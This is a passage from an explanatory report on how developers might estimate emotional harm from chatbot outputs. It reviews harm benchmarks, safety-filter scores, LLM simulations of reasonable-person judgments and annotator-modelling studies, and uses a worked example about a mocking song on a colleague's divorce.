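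MIT Media Lab also checked its grader more thoroughly than Kempermann and colleagues did. The lab's own experts agreed with 80.5% of the verdicts they reviewed. The majority view of an outside panel matched the grader's verdict in 83.3% of cases, although the panelists often disagreed with one another.

ImpactBench tests for emotional harm to users, but it can't measure that harm directly because its users are simulated and have no feelings to report. MIT Media Lab describes the scores as "not direct measures of downstream effects on users". The benchmark also concentrates on the person in the conversation, so it mostly doesn't cover the colleague.

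MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closer to what a court does, because it covers events that have already happened. An automated system reads reports of incidents involving AI and rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The reports may describe how a victim felt, but "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. An incident where the victim's distress went unreported therefore gets the same rating for psychological harm as one where the victim was unaffected.

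### How to read a score

An AILuminate grade depends on the percentage of a chatbot's answers that the grader marks as violations. The top grade, "Excellent", requires no more than 0.1%. The other grades depend on the ratio of the chatbot's percentage to a reference percentage taken from the two best small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". For example, if the reference is 2%, a chatbot that scores 0.8% has a ratio of 0.4 and earns "Very Good".

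According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models received one of those two grades in ordinary use. A buyer can conclude that these models break the listed rules about as rarely as the reference models, or more rarely. The grade doesn't measure severity, because every violation counts once, whether it is an insult or a recipe for nerve gas. If the grader treats songs about divorce as acceptable, a chatbot that refuses to write them can also get the same grade as one that writes them all.

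Suppose a developer adds a category for serious distress to a filter like Llama Guard, and the filter gives the divorce song a probability of 0.7. This is the model's confidence that "unsafe" is the right label under the developer's description. To read it as a 70% chance that the colleague will be seriously distressed, the developer would have to collect many songs with scores near 0.7, ask the people the songs were about whether they had been seriously distressed, and find that about 70% had. If only 20% had, a score of 0.7 would mean a 20% chance.

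Even after that check, the figure would be an average over all the people similar songs were written about, including some who had asked for the song. The score is more reliable for comparing two drafts about the same colleague. If one verse scores 0.7 and another 0.2, the second is probably less cruel, and the chatbot can suggest it without knowing how the colleague feels about the divorce.

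## Experiments in predicting the reaction of a reasonable person or a targeted group

A chatbot with no evidence of how the colleague feels about the divorce song could estimate this from how other people would react to it. Legal scholars have tested whether language models answer questions about reasonableness the way ordinary people do. Computer scientists have built models that predict how members of a particular group would rate a remark about that group.

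### Three human studies repeated on language models

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of lay judgement with language models in place of human participants. The models, which included GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

Asking a model directly what a reasonable person would think is a poor test, because the model may have the textbook answer in its training data or may fit its answer to what the questioner seems to want. Arbel put each version of a story to the models in a fresh session, so a model could not identify which detail had changed. He mainly checked whether changing that detail moved the models' average answer in the same direction as people's. In half of the sessions for the first two studies, the models answered as invented characters, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman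 who leans Democrat.

In the first study, on negligence, people judged someone who had skipped a precaution and caused an accident. They cared much more about whether others usually took the precaution than about its cost, which legal textbooks emphasise. The judgments of six of the seven models showed the same priority, the exception being Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the second study, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points. The shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more after that lie than after the lie about the product. On each question, seven of the eight models gave the same answer as people did.

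The table compares people's average answers with those of the models playing characters.

| Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blame if 90% of others took the precaution, not 10% (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra blame if the precaution was cheap (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |
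| How much the lie about the product mattered (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How much the lie about points mattered (1 to 7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |

The third study described a $2.99 fee that a company had hidden in the small print after promising no fees. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models ranked enforceability, consent and fairness in the same order. Five of them answered more like laypeople than like people with legal training, but with only eight models that could easily be chance.

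The models therefore predicted the direction of an effect well but its size much less accurately. Arbel acknowledges that they are better at "what tends to matter" than at "how much should we adjust". Direction is enough for some purposes. For example, if one verse mocks the colleague's loneliness and another mocks their taste in furniture, a model could probably tell which most people would find crueller.

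But a distress standard usually has a severity threshold, and applying it requires knowing the level of distress. The consent ratings show that models can get the level badly wrong. After the lie about points, people's average rating was above the middle of the scale, while the models' average was far below it. A judge who used the middle as the cut-off would have found consent based on people's ratings but not based on the models' ratings.

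None of the three studies included a question about whether anyone would be distressed. The closest question was how much a lie mattered to the customer, and the models' average ratings were within half a point of people's. That is encouraging, but the people were outsiders guessing how a fictional customer would react.

Arbel wants judges to use such simulations as they use dictionaries, to check their own intuitions, not to decide cases. Another reason for caution is that the reasonable person in law is not simply the average one. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average person may occasionally text while driving, which the reasonable person would not do.

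### Models that agree with one another too much

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times for each question.

The models' typical answers were mostly within the range of human answers, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were systematically higher or lower than people's. One of the largest gaps was on how long a government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 days for models. The models' answers also varied much less. Almost all of the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, while people's answers varied widely.

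One question close to harassment was how many inappropriate comments a coworker should make before being reported to a supervisor. It was one of only two questions on which people and models did not differ significantly on any of the three statistical tests. But the question is about when to report, and a person can be badly hurt by the first comment without reporting it.

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were male, white, over 44 or university-educated. The models' similarity score averaged 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women, where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. A gap that small would rarely change a prediction about the song.

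The lack of variety is a bigger problem, because a chatbot predicting distress has to account for how a minority would react. If 83 people in 100 wouldn't mind a song like this about themselves, a model playing 100 characters might give that answer for all of them, and a developer who counted the answers would conclude that nobody minds.

### How much of the colleague to include

Anyone who simulates a reasonable person has to decide what that person is like. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied how ordinary people decide this. Their participants read 11 fictional cases in which a defendant had caused harm. In one, a woman called Nadia shot her violent husband while he was attacking her. The researchers listed 15 features of each defendant: five demographic traits, five dispositions such as being timid or organised, and five actions.

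Fifty participants picked which of the defendant's features a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and they chose 59%. Another 50 picked the features that a reasonable person would not have, and they chose only 6%. Almost all of those were actions, such as Nadia's failure to seek help after an earlier hospital visit. People seem to imagine the reasonable person as someone much like the defendant who behaves better.

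They agreed less about which traits the legal standard should mention. A third group rated possible standards from 0 to 100. The standard of a generic reasonable person averaged 68, standards that included a demographic trait averaged 55, and those that included a disposition averaged 52. Many ratings of the more specific standards were near 0 or 100, so participants disagreed more sharply than the averages suggest. Participants gave more support to traits that were normal and relevant to the outcome.

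Wu and colleagues studied only people who cause harm. If the same pattern holds for people who suffer it, most people would accept that the reasonable colleague is going through a divorce, since divorce is common and clearly relevant to the song. They would probably disagree about whether the reasonable colleague is also unusually shy. Two developers could then get opposite predictions from the same model about the same lyrics if only one of them mentioned shyness in the prompt.

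### Juries made of modelled annotators

Many developers train a filter on the majority vote of its annotators, so a large group can outvote the small group that a comment concerns. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person running the filter choose whose opinions count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. Their model learned from each comment's text, each annotator's traits and that annotator's ratings of other comments.

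To judge a new comment, a moderator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit that makeup, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many other juries of the same makeup and reports the median of the averages. The moderator can also vary the makeup by subject, for example to have more women judge comments about women.

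A standard filter's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the annotators' group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities, which let the model learn from each person's earlier ratings, reduced it to 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement therefore came from group traits. *PLURIHARMS* later found, similarly, that GPT-4.1 did best when it had a person's own past ratings.

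Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 moderators whose juries they could analyse gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and their juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. There was no independent measure of harm, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the changed outcomes were better.

### Predicting which group a remark targets

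Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice of jurors, using the same ratings. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the remark and names the group or groups it could harm.
2. Another model reads the remark together with a short description of an annotator, and predicts that annotator's rating. The description covers demographic traits and answers to a survey, such as whether the person has been a target of toxic comments.
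3. The system combines the two by predicting ratings for the annotators who belong to the named group.

The system predicted the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that had no information about the annotators. For individual members of the group, the error was 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the baseline. The system was also better than the baseline at predicting how much members would disagree with one another, which could help a moderator decide when to ask a person.

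Identifying the targeted group was harder. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. When it names the wrong group, it then predicts the opinions of the wrong people.

Members of a targeted group have experience that other annotators lack, but they are still not quite in the affected person's position. A Muslim annotator who is paid to rate a stranger's insult to Muslims is judging the comment rather than reporting distress. The divorce song is a harder case because it targets one person. The closest group might be divorced people, many of whom would laugh at a song about somebody else's divorce.

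### Why group predictions improve and individual ones do not

Later researchers disagreed about whether demographic information helps at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation. They divide one person's judgement of a remark into three parts:

judgement = baseline + group shift + individual remainder

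The baseline is how a broad population would judge the remark. The group shift is how far people with a given demographic profile tend to differ from that baseline. The remainder is whatever the profile cannot explain.

Language models estimated how offensive most people would find a remark, then predicted whether a particular annotator would find it more or less offensive than that. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a remark on a historically sensitive subject would offend a Japanese annotator, although most annotators did not mind it. The table gives average results for nine models across three datasets.

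| Prediction | Without demographics | With demographics and reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.587 | 0.588 |
| A group's average (squared error, lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| The whole population's average (squared error, lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.128 |

The accuracy figures give equal weight to offensive and inoffensive labels, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Knowing a person's demographic profile barely changed the accuracy of predictions about that person, but it improved predictions about averages.

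The reason is that individual remainders tend to cancel out. If the remainder has variance σ² for one person, its variance in the average of n people is σ²/n, so for 100 people it is a hundredth as large. This makes it easy to see a small group shift that the remainder would hide in one person.

Other results from the same datasets fit this account. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how annotators labelled the same remark. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

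Wang and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized models, along with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might estimate the baseline and the group shift more accurately, but it could not recover the remainder from the same profile, because the remainder is by definition what the profile leaves out.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how they agree with one another, rather than by demographics, and models each cluster. This gave better results than either a majority vote or a separate model for every annotator, and it avoids assuming that people of the same race or age think alike. But a developer can place someone in a cluster only after seeing some of their ratings, so the method can't place the colleague, who has not rated anything.

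### Stereotypes and privacy

A developer can also ask a language model to generate the missing ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) prompts a model with an annotator's demographic details and has it rate a comment's offensiveness from that person's perspective. The rating is the model's guess at what such a person would think, and it may reflect a stereotype. Arbel cites an experiment in which models playing members of a group sometimes sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its real members. Giving the character a name typical of the group helped, and adding randomness made the models less likely to give every member of a minority the same opinion.

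Even predictions based on real ratings can treat a group as if it had one opinion. Fleisig and colleagues warn against this and against using a model instead of recruiting annotators from the groups concerned. Their own system's average error on individual ratings was under 0.66 for the five groups it predicted best, which included conservatives and nonbinary people, and over 1.24 for the five it predicted worst, which included liberals and transgender people. A developer who checked only the overall error would miss this difference.

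More detailed profiles capture more of the variation within a group, but they also make people easier to identify. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of traits and survey answers matched more than one annotator. Anyone who knew a person's traits and answers could therefore usually pick out that person's record.

A model given only an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did about as well as one given the full set of demographic traits, which makes it a less intrusive option. Used alone, the opinion was slightly more useful than race, although neither helped much.

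*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) argues that developers should use demographic predictions in practice only with informed consent and strong privacy protections. The colleague cannot consent because they do not know about the conversation. To predict their reaction from their age, religion or health, the chatbot would have to collect those details from the user, who may have no right to share them. Asking the user whether the colleague has ever joked about the divorce would be less intrusive and probably more informative.

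### Two rates and two decisions

The choice of group can determine whether the chatbot writes the song. In an example with invented figures, 100 people might each be the subject of a song like this one. Ten of them, like the colleague, are in the middle of a divorce and would have to face the audience at work on Monday. The song would seriously distress 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90.

The overall rate of serious distress is (8 + 9) ÷ 100, or 17%. Among people in the colleague's situation, it is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. Suppose the song has a value of 1 to the user and the guests, serious distress has a harm of 5, and the chatbot refuses when the probability of distress times the harm exceeds the song's value.

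| People the chatbot considers | Probability of distress | Probability × harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 17% | 0.85 | Write the song |
| The 10 in the colleague's situation | 80% | 4.00 | Refuse |

Both rates are correct, but they lead to opposite decisions. If the chatbot has information about both the divorce and Monday, the 80% rate is the better guide because it is based on more of that information. The user's request reveals the divorce, so relying on the 17% rate would be hard to justify.

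Neither rate shows what this colleague would feel. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the baseline is 0.17 and the group shift is 0.63, for a total of 0.80. The remainder is the true answer minus 0.80, so it is 0.20 if the colleague would be distressed (a true answer of 1) and −0.80 if the colleague is one of the two who would not mind (a true answer of 0). The chatbot would have to refuse in either case.

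Refusing only when the subject belongs to the vulnerable group would not protect everyone either, because nine of the 17 people who would be seriously distressed are outside that group. Those nine might include someone whose parents have just separated, or someone who simply hates being sung about.

The result for the overall rate could also easily change. This rule counts the song's full value even if the colleague is hurt, on the assumption that the other guests would still enjoy it. The formula that illustrated Anthropic's guidance counts the value only if the colleague enjoys the song. Under that formula, the threshold for refusing is about 16.7%, just below the 17% rate, so both rates would lead to a refusal. Developers can't measure the value of a song or the badness of distress precisely enough to rely on such a small difference.

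A chatbot could try to do better by narrowing the group further. Suppose the user says that the colleague jokes about the divorce, and the only two people in the group of ten who joke about theirs are the two who would not mind the song. The rate for people like the colleague is then 0%, so the chatbot should write the song. But if those two people were a random sample of everyone who jokes about their own divorce, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0% to 84%. The narrower group is more like the colleague, but the chatbot has too few people in it to tell how they usually react.
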